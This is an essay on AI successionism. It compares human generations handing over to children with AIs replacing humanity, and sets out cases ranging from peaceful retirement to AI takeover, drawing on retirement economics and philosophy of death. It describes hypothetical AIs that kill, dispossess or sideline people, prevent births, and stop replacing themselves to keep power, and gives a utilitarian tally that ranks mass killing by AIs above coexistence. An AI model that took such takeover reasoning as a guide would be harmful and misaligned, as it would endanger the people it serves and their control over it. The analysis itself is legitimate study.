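# Succession after death and displacement in life: human generations compared with AI successors

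## Succession and displacement: the terms and five cases

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to take humanity's place. People who hold it often compare AIs to children. They argue that every human generation gives way to the next, and that most parents accept this and many are glad of it, so people should accept AIs as their heirs too. One objection is that AIs might push aside, rob or kill people who are still alive, while children do not normally replace living parents by force. Children take over land, money and offices over decades, as their parents age and die, and many look after their parents until the end.

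*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how humanity could lose control of AI, reports that successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years. Some adherents explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, while others take more extreme positions. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes a definition from the news site Vox, which says successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct as a result. Richard Sutton, who received computer science's Turing Award in 2025, has called AIs analogous to children, in remarks from a Wall Street Journal essay reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

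### AIs as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the comparison its best-known form. In *The Universal Robot*, he argued that human beings have two kinds of heredity. One is carried by DNA, and the other is cultural, passing from mind to mind by example, language, books and, recently, machines. The cultural part already contains far more information and evolves much faster, but until now it has needed human bodies and brains to carry it. A fully intelligent robot would allow culture to continue without biology. Because such machines would learn human skills, share human goals and be shaped by human values, Moravec thought we could view them as the children of our minds.

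In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec pictured a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". A decade later, Moravec wrote in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that robots "could displace us from existence", and rather quickly. Moravec added that this is no great cause for alarm, since the robots are our progeny, that we ought to "bow out when we can no longer contribute", and that we can probably arrange a comfortable retirement first. Moravec treats the forced end, the voluntary exit and the retirement as stages of one family story, but a person living through them would find them very different.

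In the 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". The essay defines "genes" broadly, as whatever parts of a person code for that person's behaviour and that of their descendants. Hanson argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on, so on this account AIs carry our genes forward. Evolution gave people a fear of strange and powerful rivals living alongside them, but natural selection favours indulgence towards descendants, even very different ones. Hanson therefore considers it a huge evolutionary mistake to fear AIs as rivals.

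*Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post by Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, responds to the many readers who took "descendant" for a metaphor. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, Hanson writes, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier, similar thing causes and that has the same tendency to cause more. Pebbles knocked along by a kicked pebble count as descendants, but they are not worth much, since they share few features with the kicker and soon stop rolling. For Hanson, the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our support, look likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to our other descendants. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards. But the standard about harm is demanding, because human children are descendants too, and an AI that killed them or prevented their birth would fail it badly.

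One commenter on the post pointed out that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, and that stretching the word to cover AIs gives nobody a reason to care about AIs as they care about their children. Another doubted that people value descendants as such, because they love particular people, and humanity in general for the traits its members share. Both objections concern whether AIs are our children at all. But even if Hanson is right about the word, a son who kills his father for the farm is also a descendant, so kinship may settle who the heir is without settling how the heir may acquire the estate.

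Hanson's Quillette essay imagines someone who wants to stop people leaving Earth because space settlers would eventually outnumber Earth's people and might kill them. Hanson calls this a mistake, because before any settlers exist they are simply some of our possible descendants. But Hanson allows that once both groups exist, it might make sense to promote one's own side. The same should hold for AIs, which will live alongside their makers as grown children live alongside their parents. AIs can be both our descendants and our contemporaries, so much of the comparison with human generations depends on what happens while they and their makers coexist.

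### Terms for the ways one group can follow another

Replacement is the general word for one population following another, however it comes about. In succession, which is familiar from family life, one group takes over another's place in the world as the earlier group's members die of causes the successors did not bring about. In displacement, the successors take over the place of people who are still alive, by killing, dispossessing or sidelining them. In sidelining, the mildest of these, people keep their lives and perhaps their comfort but lose their influence over what happens, like a deposed king who is left a palace and an allowance.

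Overlap is the period in which predecessors and successors are both alive. Handover is the passing of work, property and authority from predecessors to successors, and it may happen long before the predecessors die. A farmer who signs over the land at sixty and lives to ninety has completed the handover thirty years before the succession. Attrition is when a population dies out because its members have too few children, without anyone killing them.

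"Handover" has recently taken on a narrower meaning in arguments about AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control to some all-powerful AI, which would then have final authority over the future of the species. An ordinary handover need not be total, and parents usually hand over control piece by piece.

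### Five cases

Predictions about AI tend to mix these elements, as Moravec's did. Five simplified cases pull them apart.

FAMILY is the ordinary case. Parents raise children, hand over work and property to them in stages, often rely on their help in the last years of life, and die of old age.

In LAST GENERATION, a case of attrition by choice, people freely choose to have no children, live out their lives, and leave the world to AIs. People in the industry sometimes voice this idea. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) recounts a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told a table of AI workers that they belonged to the last generation that would need to think about biological procreation. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a gentler, related future called "Descendants", one of twelve in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In it, AIs replace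 humans but give them a graceful exit, and people feel towards the AIs as proud parents do towards a cleverer child. Conn's outline does not specify whether those last people chose to have no children, which is an important detail.

In PENSION, humans live comfortably, generation after generation, while AIs run everything. The name comes from Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), in which taxes on robot industries pay for the whole human race to retire. This case counts as sidelining whether or not people mind. Two of Tegmark's futures fit the outline and differ mostly in how people feel about their situation. Under the "Benevolent Dictator", most people think the AI's rule is a good thing, while the humans kept by the "Zookeeper" lament their fate.

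BARRED BIRTHS resembles LAST GENERATION in its outcome. In both cases, nobody kills anyone, everybody dies in due course, and AIs have the world to themselves. But in BARRED BIRTHS, people wanted children and the AIs prevented them from having any.

In TAKEOVER, AIs kill living people or take what they own. The objection to the family comparison is about this case. Tegmark's version is "Conquerors", in which an AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them.

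| Case | Who causes the loss | Consent | Timing | Overlap | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMILY | Nobody; parents die of age or illness | Parents choose to have children and mostly choose when to hand over | In stages, over decades | Decades | From parents to children, later often from children to parents |
| LAST GENERATION | People themselves, by having no children | Yes, from those who forgo children | One long lifetime | Until the last person dies | Open, but only AIs could give it at the end |
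| PENSION | AIs, and whoever gave them the work and authority | Open: people may agree, drift into it or have no say | During people's lives | No fixed end | Material comfort for all |
| BARRED BIRTHS | AIs, by preventing births | None | One long lifetime | Until the last person dies | Open; it could be generous |
| TAKEOVER | AIs, by killing or seizing | None | During people's lives, perhaps suddenly | Short, or long for dispossessed survivors | None |

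BARRED BIRTHS falls between succession and displacement. Its people die of causes the AIs did not bring about, as in succession, but while alive they lose something most of them would count among the most important things they had. The case is useful because anyone who objects to it must be objecting to something other than killing. Anyone who objects to it but accepts LAST GENERATION must care about who made the choice.

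FAMILY is also the only one of the five cases in which the heirs are human. This difference is separate from cause, consent, timing, overlap and care. A person who approves of FAMILY and disapproves of PENSION may be reacting to the sidelining, or may just want the future to belong to human beings.

The hope of becoming posthuman oneself, for instance by uploading one's mind to a computer, falls outside all five cases. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over from our biological species reject AI successionism because they hope to become those posthumans. The dinner host in Spinney's story also had uploading in mind. If a person survives the transfer, nobody has taken their place, and if not, they have died and left a copy. Whether the person survives is a question about personal identity, which comparing generations will not answer.

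### Two stories about replacement

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. The blogger Scott Alexander retells the quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). He at first took it for an unbridgeable difference in values, but then noticed that he could imagine stories that would put him on either side.

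In the Optimistic Story, future AIs are much like humans but smarter, with hopes and dreams we could recognise. They live peacefully beside humans for a while, and some merge with them into cyborgs. Eventually the AIs and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy, and they remember their human forebears fondly. The humans mostly stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they came to enjoy artificial lovers more than real relationships. In the Pessimistic Story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, has no interest in art or philosophy, and destroys every record of human history to use the atoms.

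Someone who hears "replacement" and thinks of the first story is picturing something near PENSION or LAST GENERATION, since the story fits either. Someone who thinks of the second is picturing TAKEOVER. These two people can argue about replacement without disagreeing about any single case. The stories also differ both in how the humans lose their place and in what kind of being gets it, so preferring the first story does not show which difference matters. A story about peaceful replacement by unconscious machines would help to separate the two, but Alexander does not tell one.

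Alexander does tell the reverse story, in which scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, presumably conscious, and have hopes and dreams like ours. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back, though a determined successionist could disagree. These aliens are as worthy as the successors in the Optimistic Story, so the reason to resist must be something else, and Alexander attributes it to basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

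Hanson's dispute with his critics is similar. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's complaint, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are false and concludes that the extra fear is merely partiality toward one's own group. Carlsmith replies that some differences do warrant fear, such as an inclination to murder, and presumes that Hanson would not welcome murderous AIs either. They disagree here largely about how AIs will behave. Hanson expects AIs to fit into roughly human-shaped social roles and to stay within the bounds of law and social pressure, as humans do. Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not argued for this enough, since a system can be trained to be useful in a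 human economy without acquiring human values, and laws that protect people may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

The ambiguity persists in current arguments. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and passes control to the main system, at which point its job is done. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species. The metaphor leaves open whether humans would then be dead, childless, or alive and provided for.

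Others are more explicit about which case they expect. *Handing over humanity*, by the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), describes an employee of a large AI company who expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone might die. He was choosing PENSION over TAKEOVER, and he had already ruled out a future in which people stay in charge.

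## How human generations hand over, and why it is thought fair

In most families, children take over while their parents are still alive, though people who compare AIs to children often picture this happening after the parents have died. Americans most often lose their mother between the ages of 50 and 64 and their father between 40 and 54, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New 2021 Data Visualization Shows Parent Mortality* (2023). Fewer than a quarter of people in their thirties had lost either parent. An earlier survey had similar results. At ages 45 to 49, 26% had lost their mother and 45% their father, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Parental Mortality is Linked to a Variety of Socio-economic and Demographic Factors* (2019). In a table from the same survey, reproduced by the blog Demo Memo (2019), 34% of people aged 35 to 44 and 63% of those aged 45 to 54 had lost at least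 one parent.

By the time parents die, their children have worked for decades and the parents have usually stopped. A woman who has a daughter at 28 and retires at 63 leaves work when her daughter is 35. If she dies at 83, she has lived for twenty years after handing over her job, and her daughter is 55 and starting to think about her own retirement. Inheritance fits the popular picture of succession at death better than work does, because houses and savings often do pass then.

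Political authority passes more gradually. Nobody loses the vote when their children gain it, but each new group of voters dilutes the votes of everyone older. As a result, a woman of seventy may well live under laws and customs she opposed.

In FAMILY, the ordinary case, some people lose their position while they are still alive. Retirement sidelines people only partially at most, because they lose one kind of influence but keep others, such as their vote and their property. For those who would rather stay, mandatory retirement is a mild form of displacement. The objection that AIs would take over from living people, while children never do, is therefore too simple. Anyone who makes it needs to explain why the human version seems acceptable. Perhaps the young take very little from the old because there is room for both, or perhaps the arrangement is fair because everybody gets a turn.

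### Whether old and young compete for places

Governments have often assumed that there are not enough jobs for both older and younger workers. In 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, asked older workers in Lille to retire at 55 "in order to provide jobs for your sons and daughters". Britain's Labour government had introduced a Job Release Scheme with the same aim in 1977.

The belief behind these policies, which economists call the "lump of labour" theory, is that there is a fixed amount of work, so every older worker who stays on keeps a younger one out of a job. *Introduction and Summary* (Gruber, Milligan and Wise, 2010), the opening chapter of a book on pensions and youth employment, tested the theory in twelve rich countries by comparing the employment of people aged 55 to 64 with that of people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54, over periods of roughly twenty to forty-five years.

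Such comparisons can easily mislead. If a government encourages early retirement because youth unemployment is already climbing, the two will rise together whatever effect retirement has. Gruber and colleagues therefore looked for pension reforms that had other motives. In 1972, for example, Germany let women retire at 60 and men at 63 instead of 65, at a time when youth unemployment was very low. If the lump-of-labour theory were right, youth employment should have risen when older people left work and fallen when they stayed. It did the opposite, as these changes in percentage points show:

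| Where and when | Employment of older people | Employment at ages 20–24 | Unemployment at ages 20–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, after earlier retirement, 1972–76 | Down 7 | Down 2 | Up 1.7 |
| Denmark, after earlier retirement, 1978–83 | Down 23 (men aged 61–65) | Down 4 | Up 4 |
| Average of twelve countries, after older people's employment began to recover | Up 8.1 | Up 4.7 | Down 2.6 |

In estimates that pool all the countries and allow for national income, economic growth and the size of manufacturing, a rise of one percentage point in older people's employment also went with a rise of 0.5 to 0.9 points in youth employment.

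These figures do not prove that older workers create jobs for the young. People of all ages lose jobs in recessions, and both the German and the Danish periods include an oil shock. Gruber and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for the state of the economy, but no such adjustment is complete. Still, these studies make it hard to believe that early retirement did much for the young as a group.

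Things can be different inside a single firm. In *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2021) studied an Italian pension reform that took effect on 1 January 2012, 26 days after the government presented it to parliament. The reform kept many people at work for longer, and small differences in age made large differences to the delay. Among men who had worked without a break since the age of 23, those born in 1951 could still retire under the old rules, while those born in 1952 had to wait another four years and seven months. The researchers followed 104,182 private firms with 10 to 200 employees from 2009 to 2015, comparing firms where workers close to retirement faced long delays with firms where the delays were short or nobody was affected.

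When older workers retired about a year later, their younger colleagues' wage growth fell by 2.5%. This effect is small, since growth slowed only from about 0.64% to 0.62%. Bianchi and colleagues estimate the loss at up to €718 per worker over four years. Promotions fell more. A retirement delay of 0.7 years among white-collar workers cut promotions into white-collar jobs by 14%, and a delay of 0.3 years among managers cut promotions into management by 16%. Delays among workers in lower positions had little or no effect on these promotions.

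Nearly all the damage was in firms that had been shrinking before the reform, where each year of delay cut wage growth by 8%. Firms that had been growing showed no effect. Colleagues aged 55 and over who were not yet close to retirement lost the most, up to €2,951 each, so the people waiting for senior posts were often older workers themselves.

The two sets of findings are compatible. An economy can add jobs, but a firm that is not growing has only so many senior posts, so someone has to leave one before anyone else can have it. Positions of authority are often limited in the same way. A country has only one prime minister, however many good candidates there are. When older people stay on, younger people seem to lose little employment but rather more rank. People also lose rank and authority in PENSION, where they keep their comforts but have no say.

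### Daniels's argument from taking turns

If older people sometimes have to give up places they would like to keep, the practice needs a justification. The best-known one comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels, in *Justice between Age Groups* (1983) and the book *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988).

Daniels starts from the case of Britain's National Health Service, which reportedly denied kidney dialysis to people over 65. At first sight, this is plain discrimination, no better than turning patients away because of their race.

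But people change age, not race. A rule that favours white patients over black patients favours the same people for as long as it lasts. A rule that favours the young over the old, if it lasts long enough, favours each person early in life and disfavours them later, so everybody gets the same treatment over a whole life. Daniels describes an age rule as operating within lives rather than between them, as a race rule does.

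People may make trades within their own lives that nobody may impose between one person and another. It is sensible to go without things at thirty to have a pension at seventy, but it is much harder to justify taking from one person just because somebody else would gain more. The philosopher John Rawls criticised utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, for treating trades between people as if they were trades within a single life.

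Daniels therefore proposes that we think of the age groups in a society as stages of a single life. He imagines a person who has a fair lifetime share of health care to spread over the years, but who does not know their own age, health, income or values. In his view, a just division between the young, the middle-aged and the old is the one this person would prudently choose for their own youth, middle age and old age. Daniels thinks this person might reserve expensive life-extending treatments for the years before 70 or so, because this would improve the chance of reaching 70, and might spend the savings on help at home in old age. Under this arrangement, a patient who goes without dialysis at 75 has already had a better chance of survival when younger.

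The argument holds only if the rule is part of a lifelong scheme in an otherwise just society, so a hospital cannot simply start turning old people away to save money. People who are already old when the scheme begins can also object, since they lose treatment now without having benefited from the scheme when they were young. Daniels answers that every cohort gets priority for whatever treatments exist in its youth, but he admits that the bargain gets worse if technology improves very quickly. Davies points out in *Ageing and terminal illness* that the argument also assumes everyone lives to the same age, whereas someone who dies at forty has contributed towards an old age they never reach.

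When the conditions hold, the argument can justify large sacrifices. Daniels mentions a practice ascribed to the Aleuts, in which frail old people went off to die so that the community would not have to support them. He thought this was fair to the old people if scarcity really required it, because their own parents and grandparents had made the same sacrifice for them.

### Mandatory retirement and two criticisms

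Suppose a university makes all its professors retire at 67. A professor who is still good at the job may resent this, but she got her own post at 40 because the rule had removed somebody else. McKerlie, in *Justice and the Elderly*, uses mandatory retirement to illustrate what he calls the complete lives view, which judges fairness by comparing whole lives. The rule creates no inequality between whole lives if everyone can benefit from it when young and everyone has to leave at the same age.

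How good the bargain is depends on how much older and younger workers compete for the same jobs. In a shrinking Italian firm, an older colleague's departure does open up a post. Across a whole economy it may open up none, and then people lose their work at the end of their careers after gaining little from the rule at the start.

McKerlie thinks that comparing whole lives is not enough, and he also rejects Daniels's appeal to prudence. A prudent person planning a single life wants as much total well-being as possible. Resources usually do more good at thirty than at ninety, when illness is hard to treat and the person may already be dead, so a prudent plan leaves little for extreme old age. This may be a reasonable gamble with one's own life. But if a society applies the same reasoning to different people, it will make a contented young person happier before it helps a miserable old one,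 because the young person gains more. McKerlie denies that justice between people works this way, and would give some priority to whoever is badly off now. On his view, a retired professor living in poverty has a claim to help, and her comfort at forty does not fully answer it.

McKerlie argued that equality between young and old at a given time can conflict with equality over whole lives. If today's young people support today's old, the two groups become more equal now, but the young may end up with worse lives overall. A reviewer of his book *Justice between the Young and the Old* replied that this happens only if support from one generation to the next is interrupted. Normally, today's old people supported the old when they were young, and today's young will receive support later, so the transfers cancel out unless the system changes or there is no next generation to pay.

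The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure builds on both writers. In her thesis, *Treating Young People As Equals* (2014), she argues that successive birth cohorts should get roughly equal lifetime shares, and that institutions should spread resources prudently over people's lives. She also argues that nobody should fall below a minimum at any age. According to Clover's review of her later book, *Justice Across Ages*, that minimum means both freedom from deprivation and a range of opportunities that is normal for one's age. Unlike Daniels, Bidadanure also demands that people of different ages who are alive together be able to relate to one another as equals.

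Bidadanure explains why in *Justice Across Ages* (2023), a reply to critics of her book of the same name. Two flatmates can fairly take turns cleaning, because cleaning a flat makes nobody an inferior. But if one flatmate dominates and exploits the other for a year and then they swap, the arrangement is unjust even though their turns are equal. She makes a similar point about a society in which people have free speech only at certain ages, because people without it cannot stand as equals with those who have it.

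Whether mandatory retirement is fair therefore depends on what people lose, as well as on whether everybody loses it at the same age. A rule that ends a job at 67 but leaves people with a pension, a vote and ordinary respect can be part of a fair exchange. Taking away the vote at 67 could not be, and Daniels also finds that objectionable.

### Whether people and AIs could take turns

None of these works is about AI. The argument from taking turns depends on the fact that young people will grow old, but no living person will become an AI. A rule that moves work and authority from humans to AIs therefore operates between lives, and nobody gets back at one stage of life what they gave up at another. In this respect it is closer to a rule about race or sex than to a rule about age. Daniels's argument does not justify such a rule, though there might be other good reasons for it.

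A successionist could reply that turns need not fall within a single life. Daniels himself notes that no current generation becomes a future generation, yet most people think it right for each generation to leave the world to the next. Living people got their places from predecessors who gave them up, so perhaps they have had their turn and should give up their places too.

This reply has some force for people near the end of their careers. A woman of 66 who loses her post to an AI a year before it would have gone to a younger colleague has not lost much. A woman of 25 has lost far more, because she has waited while older people held the senior posts and now will not get one when they leave. Her complaint resembles that of the patients who were already old when rationing began, since she has borne the burdens of the system and missed the benefits. People born after the handover, as in PENSION,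 would never have a turn. A retirement rule selects people who have already had a career, whereas AI could displace people of every age at once.

The bargain between human generations also requires successors to make way eventually. People do so because they age, whether they like it or not. An AI does not age in this sense and could in principle hold a post indefinitely. A handover to an AI that did so would be the last, but the transfers between generations balance only while new generations keep arriving to take their turn.

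Developers often replace an AI model with a newer one within a year or two, so AIs could go through more generations in a decade than a family does in a century. This makes it less likely that any one machine would rule for ever. It might also give AIs that care about their own fate a reason to treat their predecessors well, because each would soon be a predecessor too. Daniels similarly argues that a human cohort that demands too much when young is likely to be worse off for it when old.

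However, the places would pass from one AI to the next and never back to humans. A peasant under a hereditary monarchy gets no closer to the throne when the king dies. Turnover could make things fairer among AIs, but humans would benefit only if the AIs' custom of treating predecessors well covered humans too. The turnover also might not last. Human developers currently decide when to replace a model, but AIs that had taken control could stop replacing themselves, or could give every new model the same goals as the old one, which would in practice keep the same power in place.

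People and AIs might still be able to take turns in another way. Political parties alternate in office even though the members of one do not become members of the other, and people could similarly lend authority to AIs for fixed terms and then take it back. This possibility gives some support to those who think a fair arrangement with AI is a matter of design. It would work only if people could take the authority back, which would become harder as they came to depend on the AIs and lost the skills to manage without them.

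Even then, Bidadanure's example of the flatmates shows that taking turns does not make domination fair. She says that her demand for equal standing hardly depends on assuming that everyone ages, and that it protects immigrants who arrive halfway through life as fully as anyone else. If the demand also applies between people and AIs, it counts against PENSION, however comfortable the humans are. A defender of PENSION could answer that the demand concerns relations between persons, and that a machine that is not a person cannot treat anybody as an inferior. But this answer is awkward for successionists who call AIs our children, since they already think of AIs as something like persons.

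## Being outlived and being killed or dispossessed: the harm to living people

A pension can partly make up for losing a job, but nobody can compensate the people whom AIs kill in TAKEOVER, so the argument from taking turns fails for them. Yet the parents in FAMILY also die, usually before their children. In both cases the older group ends up dead and the newer group has the world, so anyone who condemns the AIs but not the children has to explain the difference.

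### What death takes from people

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that although being dead does not hurt, death is bad for the person who dies because it prevents them from having good things. Philosophers who hold this view, called the deprivation account, measure the loss by comparing the life someone had with the life they would have had if they had not died then. By this measure, Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, because Keats missed decades of life that Tolstoy had.

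The same comparison shows why being outlived harms nobody. Suppose a woman dies of heart failure at 85 and her daughter lives for another thirty years. If the daughter had died young, the mother would not have lived any longer, and she might have died sooner with nobody to look after her. But if a son kills his 60-year-old father, who would otherwise have lived to 85, the son takes twenty-five years from him. An AI that kills people takes years from them in the same way, but it does not shorten anyone's life merely by running after they die.

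Natural death can still harm the person who dies. Nagel thought that dying at 82 might also be a terrible loss, because people experience their own future as open-ended and more life could be good for them even though death is inevitable. If he is right, the parents in FAMILY lose a great deal, but their children do not take it from them. The case would be less clear if AIs found a cheap cure for old age and withheld it, because people could reasonably blame them for that, whereas nobody blames children for failing to find a cure.

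Jeff McMahan refined the deprivation account in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), where he pointed out that it has trouble with people who would soon have died of something else. If a robot shoots a man whose aneurysm would have burst the next morning, then on the simple comparison the robot deprived him of one day, which seems too little.

In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argued that the strength of a person's interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely the person's present mind is connected to their future one. A newborn has more years ahead than a woman of thirty, but the woman has memories, plans and a character that tie her to her later self. The newborn has almost none of these, so McMahan thinks the woman has a much stronger interest in staying alive.

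Beings that never exist have no such interest. Nagel observed that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for Beethoven, or for the world, but was no misfortune for the children he never had. By the same reasoning, people who die to make room for an AI suffer a misfortune that the AI would not have suffered if nobody had built it.

### The separate wrong of violating rights

The robot murdered the man with the aneurysm, however little he lost. This suggests that killing is wrong for some reason besides the years it takes away. McMahan thinks there are moral constraints against harming or killing people who have not made themselves liable to it, for example by attacking someone. These constraints apply even when breaking them would lead to a better result, and they protect a woman of ninety as well as a man of thirty, although he has more to lose.

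Rights matter for property and work too. Suppose one cobbler loses all her customers to a better cobbler across the street, and another loses her shop to an arsonist. The two may end up equally poor, but only the arsonist has violated anyone's rights. AIs could take over people's work by doing it better and more cheaply, or they could seize what people own. Either kind of displacement could ruin someone. But seizure is wrong even when the victim is rich enough not to miss what was taken, while fair competition may wrong nobody, even if it leaves people in need of help. Hanson expects AIs to stay within the law, so he is mostly predicting losses from competition.

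### What people can lose while they are still alive

Suppose Marta is 48, designs bridges for a living, sits on her town council and is writing a history of her valley. AIs learn to do all of this better than she can. Nobody hurts her, and the state pays her more than she used to earn.

The money makes up for Marta's lost wages, but her projects are harder to replace. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, from conditional desires, such as the desire for water, which matter only if the person is going to be alive anyway. McMahan adds that people often benefit from trying to satisfy their categorical desires, as well as from succeeding. If Marta only wants a good history of her valley to exist, an AI can write it. If she wants to write it herself, she still can, though perhaps nobody will read it. But if she wants to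 be the engineer her town relies on, the AIs have made that impossible.

Marta also loses standing, because her neighbours no longer need her judgement. Once the council merely approves what the AIs have decided, she loses her say as well. Losing her say puts what she still has at risk, because she can do very little if someone later decides to cut her income.

Marta may not mind any of this, but that alone does not prove she has lost nothing. Nagel describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining wants, and he is happy. Yet most people would say something terrible has happened to him, because of what he was and could have been. Marta keeps her mind, so her loss is far smaller, and she may be right to be content.

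People born into PENSION, where AIs run everything and humans live in comfort, never had a say to lose, but they could govern themselves if the AIs let them. A defender of PENSION could argue that their powerlessness would come to be like a mole's blindness, which Nagel says is no misfortune for the mole and would be none for humans if it were our natural condition. The cases differ because a mole could not see under any arrangement, while the AIs keep people in PENSION from using an ability they have.

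### Eight billion people and a hundred billion AIs

Suppose AIs kill all 8 billion people now alive, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average. The killing destroys 320 billion years of life. If the AIs had outlived everyone instead, they would have destroyed none. Now suppose that 100 billion AIs live for 100 years each, and that a year of AI life is as good as a year of human life. The AIs add 10 trillion years, about 31 times what the killing destroyed.

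The table compares this with some alternatives. It leaves out any children the living might still have, since ending humanity without killing anyone raises separate questions.

| What happens | Years lived by people now alive | Years lived by AIs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live on and nobody builds the AIs | 320 billion | 0 | 320 billion |
| AIs kill everyone | 0 | 10,000 billion | 10,000 billion |
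| People live on alongside all the AIs | 320 billion | 10,000 billion | 10,320 billion |
| People live on, but this leaves room for only 95 billion AIs | 320 billion | 9,500 billion | 9,820 billion |

The total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, ranks the killing far above a world without AIs, and peaceful coexistence higher still if there is room for everyone. But if keeping people alive means having 5% fewer AIs, it ranks the killing above coexistence. The ranking changes at 3.2%, because 320 billion is 3.2% of 10 trillion.

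The total view only ranks outcomes. Utilitarianism adds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and the ranking can justify killing only with that added claim. So a person can consistently believe that the world with the murders contains more good and that nobody may commit them.

A person-affecting view judges an outcome by whom it makes better or worse off. On this view, killing the 8 billion people is plainly bad, because they lose 320 billion years and the AIs would lose nothing if nobody created them. But suppose all 100 billion AIs already exist and will shut down permanently unless they get the electricity that people depend on. The AIs now stand to lose 10 trillion years, so simply adding up gains and losses to existing individuals favours the AIs. A person-affecting view therefore protects living people much less well against AIs that already exist than against AIs that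 do not exist yet.

A rights view condemns the killing in both versions. If the AIs are persons, they have a right to life too, but a right to life does not normally include a right to kill innocent people to take their electricity. McMahan does not think constraints against killing are absolute. He allows that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, though he expects it never will be in practice. A successionist might answer that a choice involving trillions of years of life is extreme. A rights view with no exceptions avoids this reply, but it would forbid killing one innocent person even to save everyone else.

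### The replaceability argument

Philosophers debated killing and replacement long before anyone applied the idea to AI, mostly in arguments about eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without it there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter on killing animals, calls this the replaceability argument. Painlessly killing a happy pig removes its future pleasure. Breeding another equally happy pig, which would not otherwise exist, adds the same amount, so nothing is lost if only the total amount of pleasure matters.

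Singer writes that this way of thinking treats animals like receptacles for something valuable, so breaking one does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He points out that the argument applies to people as well as pigs. If it is good to create as many happy beings as possible, people should make way for much larger numbers of small happy animals, such as mice. Replacing the mice with AIs turns this into an argument for successionism.

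Singer thinks that two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit give the argument some support. In the first, a pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus, and her child has a worse life as a result. In the second, a woman conceives a child with the same defect because she will not wait three months. Had she waited, she would have had a different, healthier child, so her decision did not make the child she has worse off. Parfit and Singer think that both women acted equally wrongly. If they are right, the welfare of possible people matters, which a strict person-affecting view denies. That view also makes it hard to explain why it would be wrong to create someone whose whole life would be miserable.

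McMahan replies that Parfit's cases compare outcomes in which the same number of people exist, whereas replacement adds a new person. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Either choice gives somebody 60 years of life, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reasons for each are equally strong.

Singer does not think that people are replaceable either, because a self-aware being wants to go on living and killing it frustrates that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, newly created preferences should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it is not a gain in itself. For example, people don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this "debit view", a new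 desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only clears the debt.

McMahan thinks this answer fails. If satisfying desires only cancels debts, it can never make a life better than no life at all, and since everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, it would be better if nobody had been born. Singer saw this problem and added a second kind of value, found in things like love, knowledge and pleasure, which counts whoever has it. But if enough of this value can outweigh frustrated desires, then enough happy newcomers can outweigh one person's desire to live. Singer's theory may therefore rule out replacing people one for one but not many for one, and the numerical example has more than twelve AIs for every person killed. McMahan gives this problem of numbers as one reason he rejects all forms of utilitarianism and relies on constraints against killing.

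### Knutsson's argument about killing everyone

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, extends the problem to the whole of humanity. Many philosophers reject negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering, because it seems to imply that painlessly killing everyone would be right. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians, who count happiness as well as suffering, are in no position to make this objection. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

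1. According to traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as much well-being in total, after subtracting suffering, as any other available act.
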